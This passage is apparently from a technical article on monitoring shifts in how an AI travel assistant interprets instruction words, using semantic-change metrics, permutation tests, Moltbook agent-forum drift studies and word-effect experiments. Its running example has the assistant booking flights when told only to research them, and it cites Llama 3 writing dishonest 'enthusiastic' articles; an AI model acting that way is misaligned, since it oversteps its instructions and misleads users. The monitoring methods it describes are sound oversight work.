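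The injection experiment would be easy to copy. The operator could take reports of flights that employees had asked the assistant to book, change "booked" to "researched", and mix them into ordinary research reports at 5%, 25% and 50%. As a control, the operator could add the same number of ordinary research reports instead. The smallest share at which the two scores can be told apart would be the smallest shift in wording the metric can detect.

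The *number of senses* is harder to control for. *A Wind of Change* reports a test in which the researchers pooled each target word's sentences from two collections, shuffled them and split them again, keeping the word's frequency in each collection about the same. This mixed the meanings together, so the method's results should have correlated much less with the human ranking of changed words. On a dataset comparing German from 1750–1799 with German from 1850–1899, the correlation did fall, from 0.816 to 0.180. On a dataset comparing general German with cooking texts, it barely changed, from 0.767 to 0.763.

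Frequency explains part of this, because a word's frequency in the cooking texts was related to its human change score. Cutting every word down to about 50 uses per collection lowered the correlation to 0.576. The researchers suggest that senses account for some of the rest. If a word has one meaning in general German and another in recipes, its uses within each collection are similar before shuffling. Shuffling mixes the two meanings, so the uses in each collection become widely spread, and a method that responds to spread will still give the word a high score. Shuffling may also leave small real differences in the proportions of the senses. Across a sample of methods, it lowered the average change score only from 0.50 to 0.36 in the historical dataset and from 0.53 to 0.44 in the cooking dataset, so roughly three quarters or more of the measured change remained.

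If an agent's instructions use "clean up" for several kinds of job and "escalate" for only one, "clean up" will have the higher APD in any pair of months. Comparing each word's score with its own control score, instead of with other words' scores, removes most of this difference.

### When the texts change but the meaning does not

Shuffled controls show how high a score can get from noise alone. They don't help when the texts from two periods differ in subject or layout instead of word meaning. Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2022), in *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection*, looked for such cases among 690 English words across the five decades from the 1960s to the 2000s. They scored each word by averaging APD with a version of PRT, then read the sentences behind the highest scores. None of the ten highest-scoring words was a textbook example of a shift in meaning.

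Some of the words had very fluid meanings. "Progressive" scored between 0.778 and 0.782 in all four comparisons of neighbouring decades, so its high score reflected the variety of its uses rather than a change at a particular time. Kutuzov and colleagues suggest identifying such words by comparing random subsets of a single period. For the travel assistant, this would mean randomly splitting the March reports in two and scoring how much the use of "research" differs between the halves.

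Other words had appeared for a time in an unusual setting. "Indirectly" scored high because the 1990s texts included a long list of executives' shareholdings, with 27 sentences like "Parshall now holds 300 Class A shares indirectly". "Banish" scored high because the collection contained nearly all of a novel with a character called Banish. A change in grammatical use could also raise a word's score. "Traditionally" scored high because it modified adjectives, as in "traditionally male", less often in the 1990s texts. An agent's logs could show similar bursts if one large conference led to half of June's reports, or if the company took on a client with "Research" in its name.

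Their work also shows why a fixed alarm threshold is unreliable. "Cell" acquired its mobile-phone sense in the 2000s and scored 0.695 for that decade, slightly below the average of about 0.70 for all words and periods. "Banish" scored 0.794. A threshold low enough to detect the change in "cell" would have caused many false alarms. But the score for "cell" was a little high compared with its own three earlier scores, which lay between 0.669 and 0.673. A few months of scores for "research" from before any suspected shift would give the operator a similar baseline.

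A change in *text format* can produce a jump in the score on its own. In one version of the scores, "don" ranked third because "don't" was split into two pieces about a hundred times as often in the 1980s texts as in those from other decades. In agent logs, changes to prompt templates and tools can have the same effect. If a new template makes every report begin with the heading "Research summary", or a new search tool adds a field called "research_id", the text around "research" changes at once. Removing headings, fixed phrases and tool output before computing embeddings would help. The operator could also run the same tasks with the old and new templates to measure how far the template alone moves the score.

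A word can appear in a wider range of contexts while its senses stay the same. Baes and Haslam (2026), in *Threshold-Calibrated Word Sense Disambiguation*, examined 109,940 sentences containing "schizophrenia" in US news from 1985 to 2025. Both APD and the spread of uses within each year rose significantly. But when they sorted the sentences by sense, using similarity cut-offs calibrated on human labels, the proportion in each sense hardly changed. The psychiatric sense stayed dominant, and the "split personality" and metaphorical senses stayed rare. Journalists were writing about the condition in more varied contexts. Tahmasebi, Borin and Jatowt (2018), in *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, similarly warn that an older measure, based on how similar a word's contexts are to one another, needs very balanced collections because a new genre alters the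 result. APD for "research" could rise in the same way if the assistant started handling rail and hotel enquiries as well as flights, even if it still gathered options and left the purchase to the employee.

*Detecting Subtle Sense Shift with Polysemy-Aware Trends* (Herman and Rychlý, 2026) provides evidence on how common such false alarms are when nobody has chosen the words in advance. Herman and Rychlý searched 12 billion words of English web text and about one billion of Czech, all published between May 2023 and May 2025. Their system divided the uses of each of the 30,000 most frequent words into up to ten senses, tracked each sense by month, and flagged those with a clear upward or downward trend. They tried six variants of the method, and a trained linguist checked the top 100 candidates from each, about 250 different words per language after duplicates were removed.

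The reported precision was 25.7% for English and 50.7% for Czech, although the six English results average 24.7%. The successes included "rag", which had gained the AI sense "retrieval-augmented generation", and "whale" for an influential investor. The false alarms included "fertilizer", which had become common in stock-market news, and "signup", which was trending on fantasy football pages absent from the earlier texts. Herman and Rychlý attribute the weaker English result to spam and to new sources being added often. Both figures also rest on a lenient standard, since a word passed if it was "potentially of lexicographical interest", and only one person judged it.

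We also don't know how many shifts the system missed. A check of 500 unflagged words found none, but as many as about 0.6% of unflagged words could still have shifted. In a vocabulary of 30,000, that would be about 180 words, more than the number of genuine shifts the system found in either language.

An agent's operator has an easier task in some ways, because they have perhaps twenty instruction words to watch and know exactly when templates and tools changed. But the English results come from a huge and fairly varied body of text, while the subjects in one agent's logs can change completely in a week.

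### Comparing like with like

For an agent, the counterpart of topic is the *task mix*. The operator has an advantage over the historian here because the log usually contains the request that started each task.

In a hypothetical example, two types of task both carry the instruction to research flights. In task A, an employee wants to compare fares. In task B, an airline has cancelled a flight and the employee needs alternatives, so the assistant often places temporary holds on seats. The assistant writes to an outside system, rather than only reading from it, in 10% of its steps on task A and 50% on task B. In March, 80% of all steps belong to task A and 20% to task B. By June, after many cancellations, the shares have reversed.

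March: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%

June: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%

As with the booking rate in the earlier example, the whole rise comes from a change in the mix of reading and writing. The JSD between the two months' shares is 0.05, and its square root, which is the scale used for the benchmark's gold scores, is 0.22. With 1,000 steps in each month, the 24-point difference would be almost 12 standard errors in a standard test, and more data would make this false alarm look even more certain.

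Comparing within each task type removes it. Task A has a rate of 10% in both months and task B has a rate of 50% in both, so both differences are zero. If the operator wants a single figure, they can apply the March mix to the June rates:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%

This equals the March figure, as it should. If the assistant's interpretation had also shifted, so that in June it wrote in 20% of steps on task A, the pooled rate would be 44%, 26 points above March. With the March mix, the June figure would be 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26%, a rise of 8 points. Those 8 points come from the change in how the assistant responds, and the other 18 from the change in the mix. For text metrics, the operator can likewise compute APD or SAMD separately for reports on each type of task and average the results with fixed weights.

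The operator must assign task types from the request, before looking at what the assistant did. If the operator labels a task "booking" because it ended in a purchase, a shift from searching to buying will move tasks between labels and may leave the rates within each label unchanged. The types also need to be narrow enough that the tasks within each are similar. "Cancelled flight" could cover both a trip next month and a traveller stranded at the airport, and a change in that mix could look like a change in meaning. But narrower types contain fewer tasks, which brings back the problem of small samples, and a type that first appears in June can't be compared with March.

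### Testing a single word

A permutation test applies the shuffled-corpus idea to one word. The operator computes the change score for "research" between March and June, then pools the reports, deals them out again at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the score. After many repetitions,

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real split) / (1 + number of shuffles)

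A small p means that randomly dividing the reports rarely produces so high a score. Every shuffle uses the same reports and group sizes, so the word's frequency, its variety of senses and the sample size affect the real and shuffled scores alike. *Statistically significant detection of semantic shifts using contextual word embeddings* (2021) proposes such tests for small collections with few uses of each word. The test needs one embedding per use, because a single vector per period does not show how much the uses vary.

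For agents, the operator should shuffle whole tasks rather than single sentences, because sentences from the same task resemble one another, as the 27 about shareholdings did. Otherwise one long task can make a chance difference look significant. The operator should also shuffle only within task types, or a change in the mix of types will produce a small p by itself. Herman and Rychlý flagged only trends with p below 0.0001, and about three quarters of their English candidates were still false alarms. The trends were real, but most reflected changes in the topics of the web pages.

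The choice of score determines what the test can detect. *Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth* (Ehara, 2026) tests whether one word has a wider range of uses than another. Such tests tend to give false positives when the two sets of embeddings differ only in direction. Ehara reduced false positives by 32.5% by reflecting one set so that the average directions matched before shuffling. An operator could try the same step on the March and June reports to check whether the meaning of "research" has broadened and not just moved.

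Aida, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Semantic Change Detection via Usage Similarities*, reach a yes/no decision without embeddings or p-values. They start from the benchmarks' 1-to-4 ratings of pairs of uses. The ratings fall into four blocks: earlier uses compared with each other, later uses compared with each other, and earlier with later in either order. If the word hasn't changed, one distribution of ratings should fit all four blocks. If it has, each block should need its own. For a set of L ratings in which the rating k occurs nₖ times, the probability of the data, averaged over all possible distributions, is

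P = 3! · n₁! · n₂! · n₃! · n₄! / (L + 3)!

The method computes P for all the ratings together and for each of the four blocks, then uses either the overall value or the product of the block values, whichever is larger.

In a simplified case with two possible ratings, "same" and "different", and two blocks, the formula becomes n₁! n₂! / (L + 1)!. Suppose one block contains ten pairs from within a period, all rated "same", and the other contains ten pairs from across periods, only two of them rated "same". Separate distributions then fit about 490 times better than a single one, which suggests a change. If both blocks contained six "same" and four "different" ratings, the single distribution would fit about twice as well as separate ones. The method penalises the more complicated explanation without requiring the researcher to set a threshold.

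For the stable word "attack", the logarithm of the probability was −6213.9 with one distribution and −6282.8 with four, so the method correctly found no change. For "plane", the values were −7427.2 and −7095.6, so it correctly found a change. Gaps this large imply near-certainty, which is misleading because the calculation treats the ratings as independent. Each use appears in many pairs, so one odd sentence can affect dozens of ratings.

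The method's accuracy was 76.1% on the main English dataset, where always giving the more common answer would have scored 54.3%. Across the 20 datasets with results, it beat that rule on eleven, tied on six and did worse on three. It also outperformed embedding systems in English, German and Swedish, but the comparison is uneven because Aida and colleagues used the human ratings from which the correct answers had been derived, while the embedding systems had only the texts. They suggest that a model could supply the ratings instead, but have not tested this.

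Testing several words calls for a further correction. With twenty unchanged instruction words and a cut-off of p = 0.05, the operator should expect one false alarm per round, and if the tests are independent the chance of at least one is 64%. Weekly testing would produce about 52 false alarms a year. The usual remedy, which *Statistically significant detection of semantic shifts using contextual word embeddings* also adopts, is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the words flagged. In the standard procedure, the operator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

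p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k / m

and flags the first k words. With twenty words, the limits are 0.0025 for the smallest p-value, 0.005 for the next, 0.0075 for the third and so on. If the four smallest are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03, and all the others are above 0.05, the operator flags two words. Without the correction they would have flagged four.

The correction also requires a minimum number of tasks. Five tasks in March and five in June can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, and swapping the groups leaves the score unchanged, so p cannot be lower than 2/252, or about 0.008. "Research" could then pass only if at least three other words had p-values about as low. With six tasks in each month, the lowest possible p is 2/924, or about 0.002, which is just low enough for one word to pass alone.

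## Observations of word use in communities of AI agents

People wrote all the texts in the control studies. Text written by AI agents may have a different level of noise, and an operator needs to know that level before setting an alarm. The closest published measurement comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum meant for AI agents. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far word meanings moved during Moltbook's first eight weeks and compared the results with eight English-language communities on Reddit and a relationships board on PTT, a Taiwanese forum with 19 years of archives.

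### One coordinate system for every week

Lin and colleagues used word2vec to train one vector per word for each period, so they had to align the vectors across periods. In *Compass-aligned Distributional Embeddings for Studying Semantic Differences across Corpora*, Bianchi, Di Carlo and colleagues (2020) compare separately trained sets of vectors to maps of the same country drawn by two cartographers without a compass. The maps look alike, but one is rotated by an unknown angle.

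Their solution comes from *Training Temporal Word Embeddings with a Compass* (2019). Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, one for the word as a target and one for the word as a neighbour of other words. The method trains both sets of vectors on all the periods together, then freezes one set as the "compass" and retrains the other on each period separately. Because every period's vectors are fitted to the same frozen set, they share a coordinate system. In their main analysis, Lin and colleagues froze nothing and only started each weekly model from the compass. When they did freeze the compass, Moltbook's drift score fell by 7% and the order of the forums stayed the same.

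*Drift* here is the mean cosine distance between a word's vectors in consecutive periods. *Neighbourhood stability* compares the 25 words closest to a given word in one period, N₁, with the 25 closest in the next, N₂:

J = |N₁ ∩ N₂| / |N₁ ∪ N₂|

If the two lists share ten words, they contain 40 different words, so J is 0.25. The last column of the table shows how well a word's drift in one period predicts its drift in the next.

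| Forum | Period | Drift | Neighbourhood stability | Autocorrelation of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook (agents) | week | 0.2255 | 0.2677 | 0.167 |
| Reddit (people) | week | 0.120 | 0.384 | 0.313 |
| PTT (people) | month | 0.1113 | 0.3323 | 0.622 |

The average word on Moltbook moved almost twice as far in a week as the average word on Reddit, and it kept about 11 of its 25 neighbours, compared with about 14 on Reddit. The two measures can give different results for a single word. The Moltbook term "moltspay" moved less than the platform's average word, but its neighbours changed from payment tools to command-line tools.

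Lin and colleagues also analysed six weeks of posts from Chirper, an older forum for agents running on ChatGPT. Chirper's drift was 0.135, only slightly above Reddit's, so agent communities do not always show the doubling seen on Moltbook.

### Whether one week's drift predicts the next

Lin and colleagues correlated each drift value with the next one for about 200 high-drift words on each forum. This correlation, the *lag-1 autocorrelation*, is positive when large movements tend to follow large movements. They shuffled the order of the periods 1,000 times for comparison. The autocorrelations on Reddit and PTT were higher than nearly all the shuffled ones (p < 0.001). On Moltbook, about 41% of the shuffles scored at least as high as the real order, so the order of the weeks was not detectably different from random. Lin and colleagues suggest that people develop conventions that constrain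 how they use a word later, whereas conversations on Moltbook do not update the models that write the posts.

The figure for Moltbook would tend to be positive even without a lasting trend, because consecutive drift values have a week in common. If a word has an unusual vector in week 3, that vector will be far from the word's vectors in both week 2 and week 4. Suppose that a word's weekly vectors are independent draws from one normal distribution, with variance σ² in each of k dimensions. The squared distance between neighbouring weeks then has variance 8kσ⁴, and two consecutive squared distances have covariance 2kσ⁴. Their correlation is 2/8, or 0.25, even though the weekly vectors are independent. An operator who found an autocorrelation of 0.25 for "research" could easily mistake it for a lasting trend.

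The evidence that agents' word use has a shorter memory is weak, partly because short records lower the estimated autocorrelation. Eight weeks give seven drift values per word, and so only six consecutive pairs. When Lin and colleagues cut the longer Reddit and PTT records into stretches of eight periods, the mean autocorrelation fell to 0.021 for Reddit and 0.039 for PTT. They treat the Reddit result as support for their conclusion because its confidence interval barely overlaps Moltbook's. But Moltbook has the higher value, which is the opposite of what they propose. The Reddit result is also hard to reconcile with the 0.313 in the table, which comes from a single eight-week window on Reddit.

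### Other explanations for the higher drift

Topic probably does not explain Moltbook's higher drift. Lin and colleagues scored the eight Reddit communities separately, including four on subjects also popular on Moltbook, such as cryptocurrency and AI. Drift in the Reddit communities ranged from 0.055 to 0.100, while drift in 20 separate Moltbook communities ranged from 0.172 to 0.235. The separate scores give less support for a difference in neighbourhood stability. Seven of the eight Reddit communities scored below Moltbook's overall 0.2677, including one about AI that scored 0.111. Smaller communities have less text, which makes the lists of neighbours noisier, so the fair comparison would be with single Moltbook communities.

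The time interval matters for PTT, where each period is a month. A month gives words longer to change but also contains more text, which averages out some of the noise. The comparison with Reddit avoids this problem because the periods for both forums are weekly.

*Community age* is harder to rule out, because word use on a new forum may be unsettled whoever writes there. The only human community of a similar age that Lin and colleagues examined was r/vibecoding, founded on Reddit in February 2025. Over its first eight weeks, its autocorrelation was 0.082, lower than Moltbook's, but the order of the weeks did matter (p < 0.001). Its drift was 0.461, about twice Moltbook's. Lin and colleagues set the drift figure aside because the community grew from 25 documents in its first week to 644 in its sixth, which inflates the score. That objection is reasonable, but Moltbook also grew explosively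 at first. They accept that only a study over several years could settle the question.

Sampling noise accounts for much of the gap between Moltbook's drift and PTT's. In a shuffled control, average drift was 0.1007 on Moltbook and 0.0168 on PTT. Lin and colleagues describe this control as a reordering of whole periods, but reordering PTT's months would place texts from different years side by side and should raise the score. The shuffle therefore presumably mixed text between periods. If so, noise makes up about 45% of Moltbook's drift and 15% of PTT's. Subtracting it, as Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues did for historical texts, leaves 0.125 for Moltbook and 0.095 for PTT, which makes Moltbook's drift about a third higher instead of twice as high.

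### Two metrics that flag different words

Lin and colleagues also scored the 500 highest-drift words on each forum with a second method, average pairwise distance between XL-LEXEME embeddings. The average scores ranked the forums in the same order, with 0.093 for Moltbook, 0.081 for Reddit and 0.045 for PTT. Within each forum, the two methods ranked the words very differently, with rank correlations of 0.106 on Moltbook, 0.104 on Reddit and −0.203 on PTT. The PTT correlation is negative because it mixes grammatical words such as "or" with content words. Within each type of word, it was about 0.2.

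On Moltbook, "rescue" had the seventh-highest drift but the lowest pairwise distance among the top twenty words. "Shard" had the twelfth-highest drift and the highest pairwise distance of the twenty. If an operator flagged the top 50 of the 500 words by each method, about seven words would be on both lists, given a rank correlation of 0.106 and roughly normally distributed scores, compared with five if the methods were unrelated.

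The selection of words explains some of this disagreement. All 500 words had high drift, and restricting the range of one score usually lowers its correlation with another. The methods might agree better across the full vocabulary. Pairwise distance also reflects how varied a word's uses are within each period. Nobody has rated these words for change, so there is no way to tell which method is more accurate.

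The two methods' agreement on the order of the forums is therefore weak evidence that an alarm on one word would be reliable. Errors on individual words partly cancel in an average over 500 words, but the travel assistant's operator is watching only "research". One method may well flag that word when the other does not, and raising the alarm whenever either method flags it would add false alarms.

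### A steady average over unsteady words

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), another study of Moltbook, computed one embedding for each post and averaged the embeddings for each day. After the first few days, the cosine similarity between the daily averages was close to 1. Individual posts remained very different from one another, and phrases of one to five words kept entering and leaving use, so the stable averages may not contradict the high drift.

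These findings are compatible because an average over many posts hides most of their variation. Let p be the mean similarity between two posts, with every embedding scaled to length 1. If nothing changes between two days with N posts each, the cosine similarity between the daily averages is approximately

p / (p + (1 − p)/N)

With p = 0.1 and N = 10,000, this comes to 0.999. Posts that have little in common can therefore produce almost identical daily averages. If a word appears in only a small share of posts, its use can change completely and hardly move the average.

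Suppose an operator monitored the average embedding of all the assistant's reports. If 5% of the reports changed from listing flights to booking them, the average would move only 5% of the distance between the two kinds of report. The operator would do better to embed each use of "research" separately.

The turnover in vocabulary may also inflate the drift scores. Bianchi and colleagues found that the reliability of compass alignment depends substantially on how much vocabulary the compared time periods share. On a forum where users keep replacing phrases, some of the measured drift could come from poor alignment.

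A word's average use across a forum can also shift without any agent changing how it writes. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 Moltbook communities for 18 weeks and found that their vocabularies grew apart, with the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between pairs of communities rising from 0.39 to 0.52. Posts within many communities also became more alike, but among agents active in at least ten of the weeks, none of these communities showed significant convergence. A newcomer's first post was already more similar to the community the newcomer chose (0.47 on average) than to another community picked at random (0.34).

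A change in the mix of agents can look like a shift in word use, just as a change in the mix of tasks can. If the company added a second assistant for conference travel and pooled the logs, "research" could appear to shift even though neither assistant had changed how it used the word. The operator should therefore score each agent separately.

### Patterns that failed their controls

Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, monitored Moltbook with a program that collected 231 samples, about one every six hours, in April and May 2026. Each sample contained up to 250 posts from each of three age groups: under 2 hours old, 3 to 8 hours old, and 12 to 24 hours old. The program embedded each post's title and first 300 characters, averaged the embeddings for each group and for the whole sample, and stored the 200 most frequent words.

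Word frequencies were more alike in neighbouring samples than in samples paired after shuffling the dates as a control. The mean Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) was 0.251 for neighbouring samples and 0.318 for the shuffled pairs. Samples taken a few hours apart are therefore not independent, so several high readings in one afternoon are not each separate evidence of a shift.

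The two older groups of posts were also further apart than in shuffled samples in 10 of 13 checks, but this is weaker evidence. If the checks were independent, chance alone would produce at least 10 out of 13 about 5% of the time, and Kopteva tested three pairs of groups, which makes it more likely that at least one pair would reach this result by chance.

Kopteva's averages are misleadingly steady, like the daily averages. For each age group, the similarity between consecutive samples was about 0.96. The formula above gives 0.965 for 250 posts with p = 0.1, close to the value Kopteva measured for April. After Kopteva subtracted the overall average embedding, which all the samples share, the similarity fell to between 0.36 and 0.39. A monitor that reports the raw similarity mostly measures this shared component.

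Several apparent patterns did not survive:

- *The order of the age groups.* In April, the most common arrangement had the newest and oldest posts closest together and the newest and middle posts furthest apart. It occurred in 24% of samples, when chance would give about 17%, but in May it occurred in only 10%. A separate test that swapped the group labels could not have settled the question, because three labels have only six arrangements and p could not fall below 0.167.
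- *A constant angle.* The three group averages, measured from the sample average, pointed about 120 degrees apart. Three vectors of similar length that sum to zero must do this, so the angle followed from the calculation and carried no information about the posts.
- *An oscillation.* The similarity of posts within a sample seemed to rise and fall over several days. One part of the supposed cycle had a mean autocorrelation of −0.160 when Kopteva removed a straight-line trend from the data, but −0.003 when Kopteva subtracted each month's average instead.
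- *A memory lasting about a week.* The fitted decay times for the raw averages were between 166 and 193 hours, but the confidence intervals ran from less than a day to more than a year.

Sample size also complicated Kopteva's use of entropy to measure how evenly word use was spread in each sample, because entropy correlated at 0.92 with the number of posts. Raw entropy fell slightly from April to May, but it rose with six small samples excluded. When Kopteva then drew the same number of words from every sample's stored list, entropy fell clearly, from 6.30 to 6.14 bits, with or without the small samples.

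Kopteva chose the sampling schedule and controls before collecting the data, which made it harder to keep only the patterns that looked interesting. The operator of a single agent could likewise decide in advance which words to score, how often to score them, and which shuffled reference to compare them against.

### Using Moltbook as a baseline

It is not always clear whether a person or an agent wrote a Moltbook post. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) classified 9,838 accounts by how regularly they posted, since agents normally wake on a fixed schedule. Of these accounts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, while 54.8% posted so irregularly that a person had probably intervened. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the study, and a security breach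 closed the platform for 44 hours in its first week. Those comments and the closure both fall within the eight weeks that Lin and colleagues analysed.

The models behind the agents are also mostly unknown. Lin and colleagues searched the introductions of 10,465 agents for the name of a model or agent framework and found one in about 35% of them. A change in word use could therefore come from an owner who edited a prompt, a provider that replaced a model, or a person typing the posts. The agents' configuration also includes a memory file, which casts some doubt on the explanation that nothing carries over between their conversations.

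The words in these studies are not instructions, and the data don't record actions. "Research" in a forum post may refer to a paper, a hobby or a cryptocurrency scheme, and its vector doesn't indicate what an agent would do if an employer told it to research flights.

The studies give a rough idea of how much word use shifts in agent-written text when nothing has gone wrong with any one agent's instructions. An alarm calibrated on human writing could be far too sensitive. The average Moltbook word drifted by 0.2255, which would have set off an alarm with its threshold at Reddit's average drift of 0.120.

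Drift depends on the training method, the vocabulary and the amount of text, so Moltbook's figure would not be a safe threshold either. A travel assistant that writes reports in a fixed style might vary less than a forum full of different agents, but its scores are noisier because it writes far less. The operator can measure the assistant's normal variation by scoring "research" over several weeks in which the model, prompt and tools stayed the same. The operator should use some weeks to set the threshold and different weeks to test it.

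## Experiments that measure what a model does when given a word

An experiment can directly measure how an agent interprets a word in practice, instead of inferring this from the wording of its reports. The operator gives the agent the same request twice, once with the word in its instructions and once with a different word or none, and compares what it does. The request, tools and history are the same both times, so any consistent difference comes from the word. Each experiment describes the agent at one moment, and repeating it later on the same requests would test whether the interpretation has changed.

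### A vector for the effect of a word

*Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) uses the term "operational semantics" for how a model adjusts its output when a prompt contains a given phrase. The researchers wanted to find phrases whose effects would surprise the people who use them.

To get a vector for "enthusiastic", they first ask the model to write an enthusiastic article about some subject and keep the output, o_w. They then take the plain prompt x₀, which asks for an article on the same subject without the word, and compute

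v(w) = ∇ₑ log p(o_w | x₀)

Here e is the embedding of one token (a word or piece of a word) in the plain prompt. The gradient ∇ₑ lists how fast the log-probability of the enthusiastic article rises as each number in e increases. It points in the direction in which a small change to e makes the article most likely. Averaging the gradients over 100 prompts removes much of what is specific to any one subject.

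The cosine between two phrases' vectors shows whether they push the model's output in similar directions. For Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, Jones and colleagues counted two phrases as similar if the cosine was at least 0.98 and as dissimilar if it was below −0.5. The result is an *operational thesaurus*, which groups phrases by their effect on one model, regardless of their dictionary meanings.

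A second thesaurus, built for comparison, records human expectations. Three annotators judged whether asking for one quality should also produce another, and a pair counted only if all three agreed. To save money, the researchers had annotators label only the 1,260 pairs, out of 27,084, that the models' thesauruses had marked as similar or dissimilar. A disagreement between the human and model thesauruses predicts either an unexpected side effect or a missing effect, such as a "thorough" text that is not detailed.

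Jones and colleagues tested these predictions on new outputs. For each pair of phrases, they had the model answer 100 prompts with and without the first phrase, and GPT-4 judged which output had more of the quality named by the second. On writing tasks with Llama 3, the predicted side effects appeared in 79.7% of comparisons on average, compared with 48.1% for pairs chosen from the human expectations alone. The method was much weaker at predicting missing effects, with 28.0% compared with 12.2% for the same baseline.

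When told to be "enthusiastic", Llama 3 produced the more "dishonest" article in 97% of comparisons. One such article said the James Webb Space Telescope had found water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars. The 97% is how often the plain article was judged more honest, not the share of enthusiastic articles that contained a falsehood. This pair of words also gave one of the most striking results among the many pairs tested. GPT-4 seems to have been a reasonable judge of the comparisons, since it agreed with human annotators 97% of the time when all three of them agreed.

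### Comparing the vectors across time

An operator could compute the vector for "research" twice, once with the model's March history before the prompts and once with its June history. If the model's weights are the same and only its memory or history has changed, both vectors lie in the same space, and the cosine distance between them would be a change score.

If the provider has replaced the model, that distance is meaningless because the two models' coordinates are unrelated. The operator could compare rows of the thesaurus instead. Suppose the vector for "research" had a cosine of 0.9 with "list" and 0.2 with "book" in March, and 0.4 and 0.8 in June. The word's effect has moved towards booking, and the operator can see this without comparing a March vector with a June one. This method is similar to the neighbourhood measure for forum words, except that the neighbours are words with similar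 effects.

Jones and colleagues compared phrases within single versions of two models, so their results don't show how much these scores would vary when nothing has changed. The operator could estimate that variation by computing the March vector twice from different sets of prompts. Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, so a word whose effect on the model grew stronger in the same direction might look unchanged.

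The larger obstacle is access to the model's weights, which are needed to compute a gradient by working backwards from the output to the embedding. A company that runs an open-weight model has the weights, but one that rents a model from a provider usually receives only its outputs.

### A version that needs only outputs

Jones and colleagues checked their predictions with a test that needs no gradients. The test is even simpler to run on an agent, because the operator can count actions instead of asking a judge to compare texts.

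The difficulty is choosing what to compare the word with. In "research flights", it is better to replace "research" with words whose meaning for the task is fairly plain, such as "list" and "book". Deleting it leaves "flights", which is not an instruction, and replacing it with "handle" brings in another vague word. It is also better to run all the versions on the same saved requests, in a copy of the system where no payment goes through. The figures in this invented example are the share of requests that end in a booking.

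| Instruction | March | June, if only "research" has shifted | June, if the assistant books more in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| "List flights" | 1% | 1% | 18% |
| "Research flights" | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| "Book flights" | 95% | 95% | 97% |

Someone who tested only "research flights" would see the same rise from 2% to 20% in both cases. The reference word tells them apart. With r for "list" and a for booking, the shift that belongs to "research" is

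[p_June(a | w) − p_June(a | r)] − [p_March(a | w) − p_March(a | r)]

This gives 18 percentage points in the first case and 1 point in the second. With 200 different requests for each instruction in each month, the standard errors are about 3 and 4 points, so the operator could tell the two cases apart. The second case still needs fixing, but redefining "research" would not fix it.

An operator can use the same data to build an operational thesaurus without any access to the model. The operator computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distribution of actions that follow "research" and the distribution for each reference word, then finds the reference word with the lowest divergence. Like any comparison of actions, this method can't detect differences that the action labels don't record.

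### Redefining the word

A company worried about how an agent interprets "research" might define the word in the prompt. Redefinition tests measure how far a model follows such a definition. An early test, in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), gave a common word or symbol a new meaning and asked a simple question that depended on that meaning. In more than half of the model families, the largest model did no better than chance.

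Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested whether language models follow the definitions they are given when sorting texts into categories. Social scientists use models for this task and supply a codebook that defines each category label. A model that assigns the right label may have applied the definition or just relied on the label's usual meaning. To separate the two, the researchers moved every definition to a different label. For example, if the codebook gives the definition of a rally for the label "march", a model that follows the codebook should label a rally "march".

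They tested Mistral 7B with ten such rearrangements on 1,000 documents from each of three collections. The remaining answers were not valid labels.

| Texts | Followed the reassigned definition | Kept the original label | Chose another label |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% |
| Party platforms | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% |

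The definitions had some influence, since more answers matched the reassigned definition than the roughly 6%, 7% and 1% expected if the answers that departed from the original label had fallen evenly on the other labels. But in all three collections, answers matched the usual meaning more often than the reassigned one. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, did somewhat better in a smaller test, following the definition in 24.5% of cases on each of the first two collections, but in none on the party platforms.

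Fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples) made the models more accurate with the ordinary codebook. With the rearranged codebooks, it raised agreement with the original labels by 5 to 29 points but hardly changed agreement with the definitions.

Examples in the prompt had a much stronger effect than definitions. Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral the rearranged codebook along with similar labelled texts as examples. Its score for following the new codebook was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the examples kept their old labels. The score rose to between 0.49 and 0.70 after they relabelled the examples to match the new definitions.

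If the travel assistant's memory contains notes on thirty tasks in which "research" ended in a booking, those notes may work like labelled examples, and a new sentence in the prompt saying that "research" excludes purchases may not outweigh them. The operator would need to correct the notes as well. The comparison is imperfect, because calling a rally a "march" goes against ordinary usage, while limiting "research" to finding things out does not. The audit also used open-weight models much less capable than the current best.

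A model can also stop following a definition within a single prompt. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, added one more sentence and asked it to complete a phrase. They used 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words. For example, the instruction might say that "letter" means "mouse", and the phrase might be "The cat chased the tiny gray". The probability that the next word would be the redefined one, like "letter" here, rose from near 0% before the redefinition to 59% after it.

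The effect of the added sentence depended on how it related to the redefinition:

- "The letter eats crumbs" uses the word in its new sense, and the redefinition kept its force.
- "The mouse eats crumbs" shows the old word still naming the animal, and the model went back to preferring "mouse".
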